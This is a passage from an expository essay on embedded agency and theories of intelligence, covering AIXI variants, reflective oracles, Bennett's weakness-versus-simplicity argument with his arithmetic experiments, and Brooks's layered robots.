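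Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. The agent could search for proofs about its options from shortest to longest and act on the first one it finds. That works here, but if the universe program is harder to predict, the misleading proof can be the shortest. Another repair is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. Suppose an agent is confident that it always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It can now work out what would follow from turning right, but it concludes that it would be malfunctioning, which is a bad reason to turn left.

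The agent could also occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This often works, but an action can have different effects when it is random than when it is habitual. For example, an applicant for a security guard job might get away with one unpredictable theft, but an interviewer who could read the applicant's character would never hire a habitual thief.

People take the ten-dollar bill without difficulty, and a programmer could write an agent that does the same by comparing 5 with 10. But the programmer would already have separated the agent from the rest of the world and worked out how one depends on the other. The theory is supposed to explain how an agent could do that from inside the world. Demski and Garrabrant are not predicting that intelligent machines will pick up the wrong bill.

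### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

An obvious way to treat AIXI as part of its environment is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts (observations and rewards). Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found no detailed analysis, so they carried one out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their "joint AIXI" treats actions and percepts as a single sequence, predicts that sequence by Solomonoff induction, which weights programs by length, and then plans with the predictions. AIXI itself applies Solomonoff induction only to its percepts.

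Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on an environment where each percept copies the agent's action, so a history of action-percept pairs might begin 00 11 11 00. Ordinary AIXI includes this copying rule among its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts never falls below a fixed positive number. For joint AIXI, some sequence of actions drives this probability to zero. On that sequence, it keeps giving the correct percept a probability well short of 1, however long the history.

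That sequence comes from a 2011 proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, in which an adversary uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the digits. No computable sequence would have the same effect. Wyeth and Hutter allow for an adversary because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Its actions therefore come from a process that is not among its hypotheses, and Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about those actions. A working joint AIXI might never produce the damaging sequence, so the theorem doesn't establish whether it would behave badly.

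A small change called normalisation removes the failure. Some programs never output a next digit, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Suppose the correct digit gets 0.7, the wrong digit gets 0.001, and the other 0.299 belongs to programs that output no next digit. Normalisation divides each digit's probability by the sum of the two, which raises the correct digit's probability to more than 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that with normalisation, joint AIXI learns to predict any computable deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. The missing probability in the echo environment therefore belonged to programs that output no next digit rather than to programs that output the wrong one. Wyeth and Hutter left open whether normalisation also works when the environment involves chance.

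### Reflective oracles and Self-AIXI

Another fix is to make the agent and its hypotheses equally hard to compute. This requires a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even when that program can consult the same oracle.

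A reflective oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always returns yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always returns no, the program outputs 1, so either answer is wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. That probability is exactly on the borderline, where random answers are allowed, so there is no contradiction.

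Reflective AIXI's hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle. It can run on the same kind of machine, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. This solves the grain of truth problem in game theory, which is to find a broad set of strategies that includes the best response to any beliefs about which of those strategies the other players are using. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a solution that covers every computable game, even if the players don't know which one they are playing. Agents that repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act on it end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. An ordinary program can approximate these agents ever more closely, but it can't compute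 how close it is at any point.

The same device helps with the echo environment. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved that a predictor of this kind always learns that each even digit repeats the one before it, no matter who chooses the odd digits. It also learns computable rules that involve chance, and its expected total squared error has an upper limit, which is lower for rules with shorter descriptions. Wyeth and Hutter's question about chance remains open for the ordinary predictor.

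Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is also uncertain about its own behaviour. It keeps separate beliefs about its environment and about the policy it is following. At each step it predicts its own later actions and picks the action that looks best given those predictions, rather than planning far ahead. Catt and colleagues showed that it comes to behave like AIXI, but only under assumptions that Kim and Lee call ad hoc. Kim and Lee replaced these assumptions with a small amount of random exploration and proved that the agent eventually behaves close to optimally, provided its beliefs allow for the policy it is actually following. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct beliefs that meet this condition.

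Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, but they consider its unlimited computing power a serious limitation. It can think about agents like itself, but it doesn't have Emmy's problem of being smaller than her world. Nobody knows how it would treat the possibility of improving itself.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else, so learning about one doesn't change its beliefs about the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes separate models from joint ones by their inputs. A model of an environment takes actions as inputs and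 a model of an agent takes observations, but a joint model has no outside inputs because it includes both the agent and the environment.

In such a model, an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an AI play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Under orthodox game theory, each copy should defect, because defecting scores more whatever the other player does. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates. These agents also expect others to resemble them because they favor short programs, and a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

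Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is rational. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes, and a choice made in one room doesn't cause a choice in another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts evidential decision theory, which also counts what the action is evidence of. One practical reason it gives is that today's large predictive models estimate what tends to accompany an action and can't easily represent an intervention.

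The framework avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", a positive probability for every possible action. Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray example still applies, because a prediction about an action the agent never takes can be well defined but absurd. The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the agents come close to acting optimally by their own beliefs. Further conditions are needed to make those beliefs right about the actions they don't take.

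### Agents that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring's 2012 theory begins with a "space-embedded" agent. Its code and memory are stored in the environment, where other processes can alter them, but a separate machine still runs the code. No such agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for each agent there is an environment that detects its code and gives it no reward, while giving every other agent the maximum.

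In Orseau and Ring's "space-time-embedded" version, the environment also performs the agent's computation. The agent is a string of bits, and a designer chooses only its initial state, up to a maximum length. The laws of the environment then determine what the string becomes, and the designer's formula adds up the expected usefulness of the results. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent is a square patch of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart", and its score is the number of steps the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial patch is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may have to detect and avoid gliders.

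Orseau and Ring's framework accounts for death and has no fixed boundary between the agent and the world. It leaves self-reference to the agents, since the designer scores every possible initial patch and picks the best one, whether or not that patch reasons about itself. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this designer is another Alexei, a superintelligence that looks at the world from outside. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the framework gives no way to calculate the probabilities of what the environment will do, and Orseau and Ring admit they "greatly lack insight" into that part of their equation.

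*The World Is Bigger!* starts from a similar picture but concentrates on the agent's limited size. Each part of the environment changes according to its immediate surroundings, as each cell in the Game of Life depends on its eight neighbours. The simulated agent is an automaton, a simple machine with an internal state, which occupies a finite region of this environment. If everything that influences the region passes through the agent's inputs, the automaton is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary agent that observes only part of its environment. Emmy can therefore observe and act through something like input and output channels while being part of the world, but the size of the region she occupies limits her memory.

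This gives a precise form to the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is always too large for an agent to learn completely, so the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a final solution. To measure adaptation, *The World Is Bigger!* defines "interactivity" as the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that produces it when given the agent's past. Repetitive behaviour scores low because a short program can produce it even without the past, and random behaviour scores low because the past doesn't help to predict it. An agent scores high if its behaviour is complex but follows from its experience.

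An agent that maximises a practical version of this measure does worse if it stops learning. That conclusion is partly built into the measure, which compares a predictor that keeps learning with one that doesn't and is zero when the two are the same. The experiment, in which agents observed only their own actions and had to keep their interactivity high, is more informative. Standard non-linear deep networks failed and produced actions without predictable structure. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, succeeded and did considerably better with more layers. The task was artificial, but the results suggest that continual learning is difficult for standard networks even without a complicated world to learn about.

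### Why being embedded does not require a robot

None of the four features of an embedded agent involves a camera or a hand, so a chatbot on a server is as embedded as a robot. The five-and-ten problem doesn't require sensors either. Some of the problems even apply more to the chatbot. A popular language model runs as many identical copies at once, so whether an agent also decides for its copies matters more for it than for a single robot with its own history.

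It follows that "human-level intellect requires an embedded agent" is true of any machine anyone could build, and does not rule out language models. The more substantial claim is that such an intellect must represent itself as part of the world. An artificial scientist could use this ability, for example, to notice that heat from its own computers was disturbing a measurement. But people manage this without a theory of embedded agency, so engineers might build a machine that does so before anyone can explain how it works. Bennett goes much further, arguing from AIXI's position outside its world that intelligence is not a property of software.

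## The argument that intelligence is not a property of software

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that intelligence cannot belong to the program, because a program has no effects until a machine runs it. In his view, any claim about an AI's intelligence has to cover the program, the machine and their surroundings together. People often think of an AI instead as a program that could run on any suitable computer.

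### Software, interpreter and environment

Bennett's argument has three parts. The software is f₁. The interpreter, f₂, is whatever turns the software into behaviour, such as a computer and its wiring. The environment, f₃, is where that behaviour succeeds or fails, and it includes the people who judge the result. In his 2025 survey, Bennett treats f₂ as a function that takes a program and returns a behaviour, and f₃ as a function that takes a behaviour and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Success is therefore a matter of

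f₃(f₂(f₁))

Suppose a program controls a greenhouse heater by sending a 1 whenever the temperature drops. If an electrician swaps two wires, the 1 turns the heater off and the plants freeze. The program hasn't changed, but f₂ has. If the gardener then replaces the plants with a species that needs frost, f₃ changes and the same behaviour succeeds. Bennett calls a claim about f₁ alone "subjective" because its truth depends on an interpreter that the claim leaves out.

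Bennett calls the habit of ignoring the interpreter "computational dualism". René Descartes thought that mind and body were separate substances that interacted through the pineal gland in the brain. Bennett thinks AI researchers have kept this picture but replaced the gland with a computer. He argues that software is only a configuration of hardware, since two computers in exactly the same physical state must contain the same software. He therefore rejects the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's description of ordinary software as "immortal", meaning that it can outlive any particular machine.

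Nearly everyone would agree that a heater controller needs correct wiring. Bennett makes the more ambitious claim that even the theoretically best program is best only relative to an interpreter, and he relies on a result about AIXI to support it.

### AIXI and its reference machine

AIXI gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe, but the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) compares two programming languages, one of which has a built-in command for the Fibonacci sequence. The first hundred Fibonacci numbers take one short line in that language and a longer program in the other. In the theory of AIXI, the role of the language is played by the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the candidate programs and is used to measure their length.

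For a system that only predicts, the choice of machine matters little. A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator goes in front of it, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to the shortest description of any sequence. On a predictable sequence, Solomonoff induction makes at most a constant multiple of that description's length in mistakes. A worse machine therefore raises this limit by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence.

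This works because the next digit appears whatever the system predicted, so a system that starts with bad assumptions still receives evidence against them. An agent, however, observes only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial assumptions imply that an action would be disastrous, it may never try the action and never learn that it was safe.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turned this weakness into a proof. They constructed a reference machine that makes AIXI follow almost any rule they like, as these steps show for the rule "always press the left button":

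1. Imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent presses left. If it ever presses right, it gets a reward of zero forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".
2. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program. AIXI might then give it a weight of about 99 per cent and leave 1 per cent for its ordinary mixture of hypotheses.
3. While AIXI presses left, the hell environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions. No observation can shift the weight from one to the other.
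4. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so pressing right has an expected value of at most 0.01. AIXI keeps pressing left as long as it expects to average more than that.

The right button might give a reward of 1 every time, but AIXI would never find out. A small change to the reference machine is enough to produce this behaviour. With these numbers, the new machine can run any program written for the old one by using a 7-bit translator. In pure prediction, this change would raise the limit on mistakes by a small multiple of 7, but it can deprive an agent of nearly all the reward it could ever have earned.

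AIXI can fail even at prediction if it treats the task as a series of actions with long-term rewards. Leike and Hutter describe a case where AIXI earns a point for each correct digit but sticks to a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. It would succeed if it maximized only the next reward, because the prospect of losses in the distant future would then not affect its choices. In their other construction, which applies to an AIXI with a fixed lifespan, the reference machine averages over every way of relabelling the actions, so AIXI rates all actions as equally good.

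These results also affect Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected reward across all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the test, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the two machines differ. An agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the test uses a suitable reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

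They consider some reference machines more sensible than others and call the ones in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Such an agent eventually does well on average whatever machine it uses, but it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Whether hardware changes what a program is

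The result about AIXI gives less support to the argument about computational dualism than it first appears to. A reference machine is a language for measuring hypotheses. It isn't the computer that runs AIXI, because no computer could run it. Changing the reference machine changes AIXI's initial beliefs, much as editing f₁ would. Leike and Hutter showed that an agent's success depends on its initial beliefs, and that its score depends on how the test weights environments. They did not show that the same agent becomes more or less intelligent on different hardware. Bennett presents the three functions as an informal analogy, "with significant abuse of notation".

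Critics can also point out that a program behaves the same on any computer that runs it correctly. A chess program that follows fixed rules will choose the same move on a phone as on a laptop, provided both have time to finish. An engineer can judge how well it plays without knowing what the chips are made of, and the program can outlive the machine it runs on.

Bennett's account contains two replies. First, the word "correct" already assumes an interpreter. A computer is correct if it follows an agreed specification, and the same string of bits could do something else, or nothing, on a chip with a different specification. Second, Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, grants that many implementations can provide the same interface, but notes that they take different amounts of time and energy. He defines intelligence as how efficiently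 a system adapts, counting both the examples and the energy it needs. By that definition, two computers that always give the same answers can differ in intelligence.

The first reply is weak because one can make an objective claim about how a program behaves on any computer that meets a stated specification and is connected to stated inputs and outputs. That claim includes an interpreter, as Bennett requires, without naming a particular piece of hardware. The reply about resource use is stronger but depends on Bennett's definition. If human-level intellect means the ability to do what a human scientist does, a machine that uses a thousand times more electricity than a brain could still have it. Hardware would matter only if it made the system too slow or too expensive to do the work, or if it limited what the system could learn.

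### Putting the mind inside the environment

Bennett's alternative, "pancomputational enactivism", combines the enactivism that he and Maruyama drew on in 2021 with pancomputationalism, the view that everything is a computational system. To combine them, he rearranges the three functions as f₂(f₃(f₁)). The interpreter is now the laws of nature, the environment runs on those laws, and the mind is part of the environment, which removes the boundary that AIXI has between agent and world.

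The formal theory starts with very little, and the greenhouse is enough to illustrate it:

- A **state** is one complete way the environment could be, and Φ is the set of all states.
- A **declarative program** is a set of states, f ⊆ Φ. It is true in those states and false in all others, so it works like a fact. Let c be "it is cold", d be "it is damp" and h be "the heater is on".
- An **abstraction layer** is a body, or any other part of the world through which a system can act. Its **vocabulary**, v, is the set of declarative programs that it can realise. For this controller, v = {c, d, h}.
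- A **statement** is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true together. Leaving a program out leaves the matter open, so {d} means that it is damp and gives no information about the heater. If any combination is possible, there are eight statements, including the empty one.
- A **completion** of a statement contains everything in that statement and possibly more. The **extension** of a statement x, written Eₓ, is the set of all its completions, including x itself.
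- A **task** is a pair ⟨I, O⟩, where I is a set of inputs and O is the set of correct outputs. Every output is a completion of an input.
- A **policy**, π, is a statement that limits which outputs the system may choose. It is correct if the completions it shares with the inputs are exactly the correct outputs, or E_I ∩ E_π = O.
- The **weakness** of a policy is the number of statements in its extension. A weaker policy rules out less.

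Programs in Bennett's theory are physical things, not instructions for a computer to carry out. A policy is physical too, because it is a condition that some part of the environment satisfies. Bennett thinks this removes the need for a separate interpreter.

### Choosing the weaker policy

Suppose the controller has records only from cold weather, when the heater should be on. The input is {c}, and the correct outputs are {c, h} and {c, d, h}. Two policies fit these records:

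| Policy | Statements it permits | Weakness | Outputs for {c} | Outputs when {d} is also an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {h}: the heater is on | {h}, {c, h}, {d, h}, {c, d, h} | 4 | {c, h}, {c, d, h} | {c, h}, {d, h}, {c, d, h} |
| {c, h}: it is cold and the heater is on | {c, h}, {c, d, h} | 2 | {c, h}, {c, d, h} | {c, h}, {c, d, h} |

When damp weather arrives, the plants also need the heater to prevent mould, so the correct outputs now include {d, h}. The weaker policy already permits this output, so it generalises to the larger task. The stronger policy fails because it added a condition about cold that the records didn't require. However, if damp weather called for leaving the heater off, {h} would be wrong. A weaker policy can therefore generalise further, but it won't always be right.

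Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, tries to prove that weakness is the best guide on average, assuming that every task is equally likely. In the greenhouse, damp weather adds two possible outputs that the records did not cover, {d} and {d, h}. Either, both or neither might be correct, which gives four possibilities. The policy {h} permits everything required in two of them, where the correct addition is {d, h} or nothing. The policy {c, h} does so only where nothing is added. In general, if there are N uncovered outputs and a policy permits n of them, it permits everything required in 2ⁿ of the 2ᴺ possibilities. The weakest policy permits the most uncovered outputs, so it is the most likely to permit everything required.

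Bennett summarises the result as a rule: "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." He offers it as an alternative to Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

In the greenhouse example, the weaker policy is also shorter, but a shorter policy isn't always weaker. "All things are blue crabs" is short but rules out nearly everything. Bennett also gives a formal example with six possible statements, where the policies {z} and {j, k} both fit the data. The shorter policy, {z}, permits two of the six statements, while {j, k} permits four, so a learner picks {j, k} if it prefers weak policies and {z} if it prefers short ones.

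### The arithmetic experiments

Bennett tested the two preferences on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input followed by four for the answer. For instance, two plus three could appear as 10 11 0101. There are 16 possible inputs, so each operation has 16 correct strings.

Each trial began by deleting the same bit from copies of all 16 strings, and the task was to fill it in. The program then received between 4 and 14 of the complete strings as examples and found two logical rules that fitted them, the weakest and the shortest. Finally, it used each rule to predict the missing bit in all 16 strings. A rule generalised if its predictions matched the 16 correct strings exactly. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples, with fewer trials where there were more examples because those took longer. The reported rates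 of generalisation were:

| Operation | Examples given | Weakest rule | Shortest rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% | 2.1 |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% | 5.0 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% | 2.2 |

The weakest rule therefore generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. The original paper also gives this as "between 110−500%" of the shortest rule's rate. Bennett's 2025 survey overstates it as a "110-500% improvement", when the improvement was 10 to 400 per cent. Bennett's thesis has the correct wording in its abstract but the inflated wording in a chapter summary.

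Both ends of the range come from trials with only six examples, where the evidence is weakest. For addition, the margins of error were nearly 4 percentage points on each side, so 11 and 10 per cent are indistinguishable. For multiplication, the fivefold advantage is the difference between 5 and 1 per cent. The results with 14 examples are much more convincing, especially 68 against 24 per cent for addition. The thesis's summary reports that weak policies have a greater advantage when there are fewer examples, but for addition the advantage grew with the number of examples.

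Bennett also measured what share of the 16 correct strings each rule predicted, even if the rule failed overall. The weakest rules averaged between 74 and 98 per cent, and the shortest between 48 and 93 per cent. This measure favours weak rules by design, because it does not penalise wrong predictions. A rule that permitted every string would score 100 per cent.

The experiments show that weakness can be a better guide than length on two small, noise-free problems with 256 possible strings. They did not involve neural networks, robots or scientific data. Bennett suggests that language models may make things up because their training minimises prediction error rather than maximising weakness, but he leaves testing this to future research.

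### Are all tasks equally likely?

Bennett defends the assumption that all tasks are equally likely by arguing that any other assumption would mean the environment preferred some goals to others. He writes that the environment determines what exists but is otherwise impartial.

Impartiality in this sense does not make tasks equally common. Organisms and machines face only a small selection of all possible tasks, which depends on physics, evolution and what people want done. A chemist, for example, is far more likely to meet a reaction that speeds up steadily with heat than one that speeds up only at prime-numbered temperatures. Bennett accepts that other preferences could do better than weakness on selected tasks, and the tasks that matter in practice are selected in this way.

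The way the proof counts successes is also a problem. In the greenhouse, it counts {h} as a success if damp weather adds no correct outputs. But {h} would still permit {d, h} in that case, which would be a mistake, and Bennett's definition of a correct policy doesn't allow mistakes. By that definition, {h} is correct in one of the four possibilities, where only {d, h} is added, and {c, h} is also correct in one, where nothing is added, so the two policies are equally good. The same is true in general, because once the inputs are fixed, each policy is correct for only one set of outputs.

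This tie is to be expected from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no algorithm does better than any other across all problems. Bennett cites the theorem to explain why a preference for simplicity shouldn't work in general, but it creates the same problem for a preference for weakness. His proof gets a different answer because it counts only the correct outputs a policy rules out and ignores the incorrect ones it allows. That standard makes sense if keeping an option open does little harm, and it fits his informal reasoning that a less specific statement contradicts fewer possibilities. It is harder to justify for an agent that has to act, since a wrong action can be as harmful as a missed opportunity.

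Weakness also depends on the vocabulary, much as simplicity depends on the reference machine. In the example with {z} and {j, k}, adding three statements that contain z but complete none of the inputs would make {z} the weaker policy, by five to four. Bennett treats this dependence as an advantage because a body's sensors, effectors and internal parts fix its vocabulary, making the choice of vocabulary a physical fact rather than a convention. Changing the body then changes which policies are weak. But somebody still has to decide which facts about a computer or an animal belong in its vocabulary, and Bennett gives no procedure for doing this in a real system.

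### Scale, simplicity and weakness

If weakness is the real source of generalisation, it is puzzling that simple explanations so often work. Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that the vocabulary creates the link between simplicity and generalisation. If a vocabulary contained every possible declarative program, it would have a single program for "it is cold and the heater is on". Every policy could then be one program long, so length could not be used to predict which policy generalises.

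Real bodies have finite vocabularies, so only some policies can have short forms. Engineers design programming languages so that the most versatile operations are easy to express, and Bennett thinks natural selection does something similar for organisms. Short policies therefore tend to be weak. He compares this to the link between ambulances and death, where serious injuries make people more likely both to be picked up by an ambulance and to die. Similarly, he argues, weakness makes policies generalise and, in a well-designed vocabulary, also makes them short.

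This explanation means that a preference for simplicity can be useful in practice even if Bennett's theory is right. Bennett's 2025 survey accordingly treats weakness as one of three broad approaches to making a system more intelligent, which researchers can combine:

- **"Scale-maxing"** uses more computing power, more data and larger models. GPT-3 is his standard example. He accepts that scale will eventually work, but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence".
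- **"Simp-maxing"** prefers simpler models. AIXI is the purest case, and machine-learning engineers do something similar when they penalise a network for complexity.
- **"W-maxing"** prefers the weakest constraints that still meet the requirements. In his later work, this includes letting the lower levels of a system adapt as well as the software.

He still expects an artificial scientist to need a combination of approaches, along with both step-by-step search and the approximate pattern-learning of neural networks. His argument against relying on scale alone is that current models need too many examples and too much energy, and that novel situations by definition provide few examples. The theory of weakness doesn't settle how well large models cope with novelty, which has to be tested by experiment.

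Bennett's idea of adaptation at lower levels is the part of his theory most directly relevant to hardware. He describes a system as a stack of layers, each running on the one below. A language model, for example, runs on a software library, which runs on a graphics chip. In most current AI, the software adapts while the chip's design stays fixed. In an animal, cells and organs adapt too, each at its own scale. Bennett's "Law of the Stack" is a theorem that a layer can adapt only as far as the weakness of the policy in the layer below allows. If the lower layer permits only a few behaviours, no program above it can produce more.

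A swarm of drones illustrates the practical benefit. The swarm breaks up if it loses a single drone that coordinates all the others, but it can carry on after losses if each drone coordinates with its neighbours. Bennett calls examples like this aids to intuition rather than empirical proof. Evidence that cells adapt efficiently also wouldn't show that a fixed chip is too restrictive for science, because a general-purpose computer can behave in an enormous range of ways.

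The latest version of this argument, from January 2026, claims less than the attack on computational dualism. Bennett says living systems adapt more efficiently than today's AI, whose lower layers are fixed, but he says this does not apply to all possible future AI. Reconfigurable chips already allow some adaptation below the level of software. His theory doesn't require flesh or a humanlike shape, since he counts a laptop as an abstraction layer. A language model on a server is therefore a physical system with its own vocabulary, and the theory gives no reason to think that this vocabulary must be too small for human-level intellect.

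### Why he expects safer but more limited machines

Some fears about superintelligence start from an agent like AIXI, which pursues its goals well in almost any environment. Bennett thinks these fears rest on computational dualism because they treat the agent's ability as independent of its body. He proposes an upper limit on intelligence that takes the body into account.

The limit uses a quantity he calls "utility", which measures how much room a body leaves for weak policies. Utility is the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. In the greenhouse's first task, the weakest correct policy permits four statements and two outputs are correct, so the utility is 4 − 2 = 2. The most intelligent system possible for a task would have the vocabulary with the highest utility and use the weakest correct policy in it.

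Utility is greatest when the vocabulary contains every declarative program. No physical system can have such a vocabulary, because a bounded region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. A large vocabulary also makes learning harder. Three independent programs give 8 statements to search, while thirty give more than a billion. More utility doesn't always help. If the controller gained a program for "it is dark", the utility of its first task would rise from 2 to 4, but its best policy would still be {h}. Similarly, Bennett writes that more intelligence would be unlikely to improve someone's driving.

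Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence "will be safer, but more limited, than has been theorised". It will be more limited if the comparison is with AIXI, since anything engineers can build will fall short of an uncomputable ideal. But human brains are finite too, and Bennett does not calculate the limit for any real machine, which could be far above human ability. A machine could also be dangerous without coming near its limit, if it were better than people at something harmful or if people gave it control over something important. The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that software could be all-powerful, but very little reason to expect it to be safe.

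## The view that intelligence needs a body

Bennett's theory counts even a laptop as a body, so it leaves open whether a machine has to sense and move through physical space. Many roboticists, neuroscientists and philosophers think it does, but they make four different claims that are easy to confuse:

- A body helps intelligence develop and shapes the form it takes. The philosophers Michael Anderson (2003) and Anthony Chemero (2023) argue for this in the case of humans.
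- A body is the practical route to machine intelligence, even if other routes exist. The position paper *A Call for Embodied AI* (2024) takes this view.
- A body is necessary. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, made this his starting hypothesis. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, and Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, defend versions of it.
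- Only a living body will do, so a robot would fail too. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, holds this about general intelligence, and Barandiaran and Almendros hold something close to it about autonomous agency.

Evidence for a weaker claim may not support a stronger one. Walking to school helps a child learn the way, but that doesn't show that nobody could learn it from a map.

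### A robot built in layers

A robot like Shakey did nothing useful until its separate programs for perception and planning worked together. Brooks instead divided his robots' control systems into layers, a design he called the subsumption architecture. Each layer connects sensors to movement and produces some behaviour by itself, and engineers add new layers on top of those that already work.

His first robot, Allen, measured distances by sonar and kept track of how far it had travelled. It had three layers:

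1. The bottom layer avoids obstacles. It treats every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, and the force falls with the square of the distance, so an obstacle one metre away pushes four times as hard as one two metres away. The robot moves in the direction of the combined force if that force is strong enough. A separate reflex stops the robot if something is right in front of it. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried away.
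2. The middle layer makes the robot wander. It picks a random direction every ten seconds or so, adds the forces from the obstacles, and sends the result in place of the bottom layer's command. The stop reflex keeps working as before.
3. The top layer looks for distant places and heads towards them. Obstacles can still push the robot off course, so this layer checks how far the robot has actually moved and corrects the heading.

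A higher layer takes control by sending a message that replaces the lower layer's message for two ticks of the clock, or about 0.08 seconds in most of these robots. The lower layer takes over again unless the higher layer keeps sending messages.

Very simple hardware could run such a program. Tom and Jerry were toy cars with four one-bit infrared sensors each, and their entire three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer drove the car toward moving objects and another stopped it before a collision, so the car followed people around at a short distance, although no part of the program represented that as a goal.

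Allen stored no map of the room. Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. If somebody moves a chair, a stored map becomes wrong, but the next sonar reading is correct. The difficulty is sensing the right things often enough. However, he later clarified that a robot can have representations that are partial models of the world, as quoted in Jordanous's (2020) historical study *Intelligence without Representation*.

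This approach led to the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world. In Brooks's strict interpretation, the system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typed input and output do not count. A language-model agent at a terminal therefore does not meet this requirement, regardless of what it achieves.

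Brooks hoped that the layers would eventually reach much higher abilities. A diagram in his memo *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985) shows eight levels. Allen could do the lowest three, which are avoiding objects, wandering and exploring. The other five are building maps, monitoring changes, identifying objects, planning changes to the world, and reasoning about how objects behave. The higher levels proved difficult to reach. Herbert, a later robot with 24 processors and an arm for collecting drink cans, was unreliable. Engineers also found that higher layers interfered with lower ones, so a small change could force them to redesign the whole controller.

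### The argument from evolution

Brooks expected the upper levels to be the easy part, based on the history of life. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Nearly all of that time went into evolving organisms that could sense their surroundings and move around well enough to survive and reproduce. Brooks inferred that this is the hard part of intelligence, and that language, reasoning and expert knowledge are fairly simple once sensing and movement are in place.

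Brooks considered the rival view that evolution sped up because symbols had emerged, so AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the earlier stages. He replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. This was a fair comparison of mobile robots in 1990, but it didn't test whether a system needs to be a mobile robot to reason.

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, offers a better explanation of the timetable. Once people had language, they could store knowledge and teach it to their children, and culture passes on information much faster than genes do. The higher skills could therefore have spread quickly even if they were hard to acquire at first. Brooks's dates also support his argument less than the summary suggests, since almost 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish. Much of that time went into the evolution of cell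 chemistry rather than of seeing and walking.

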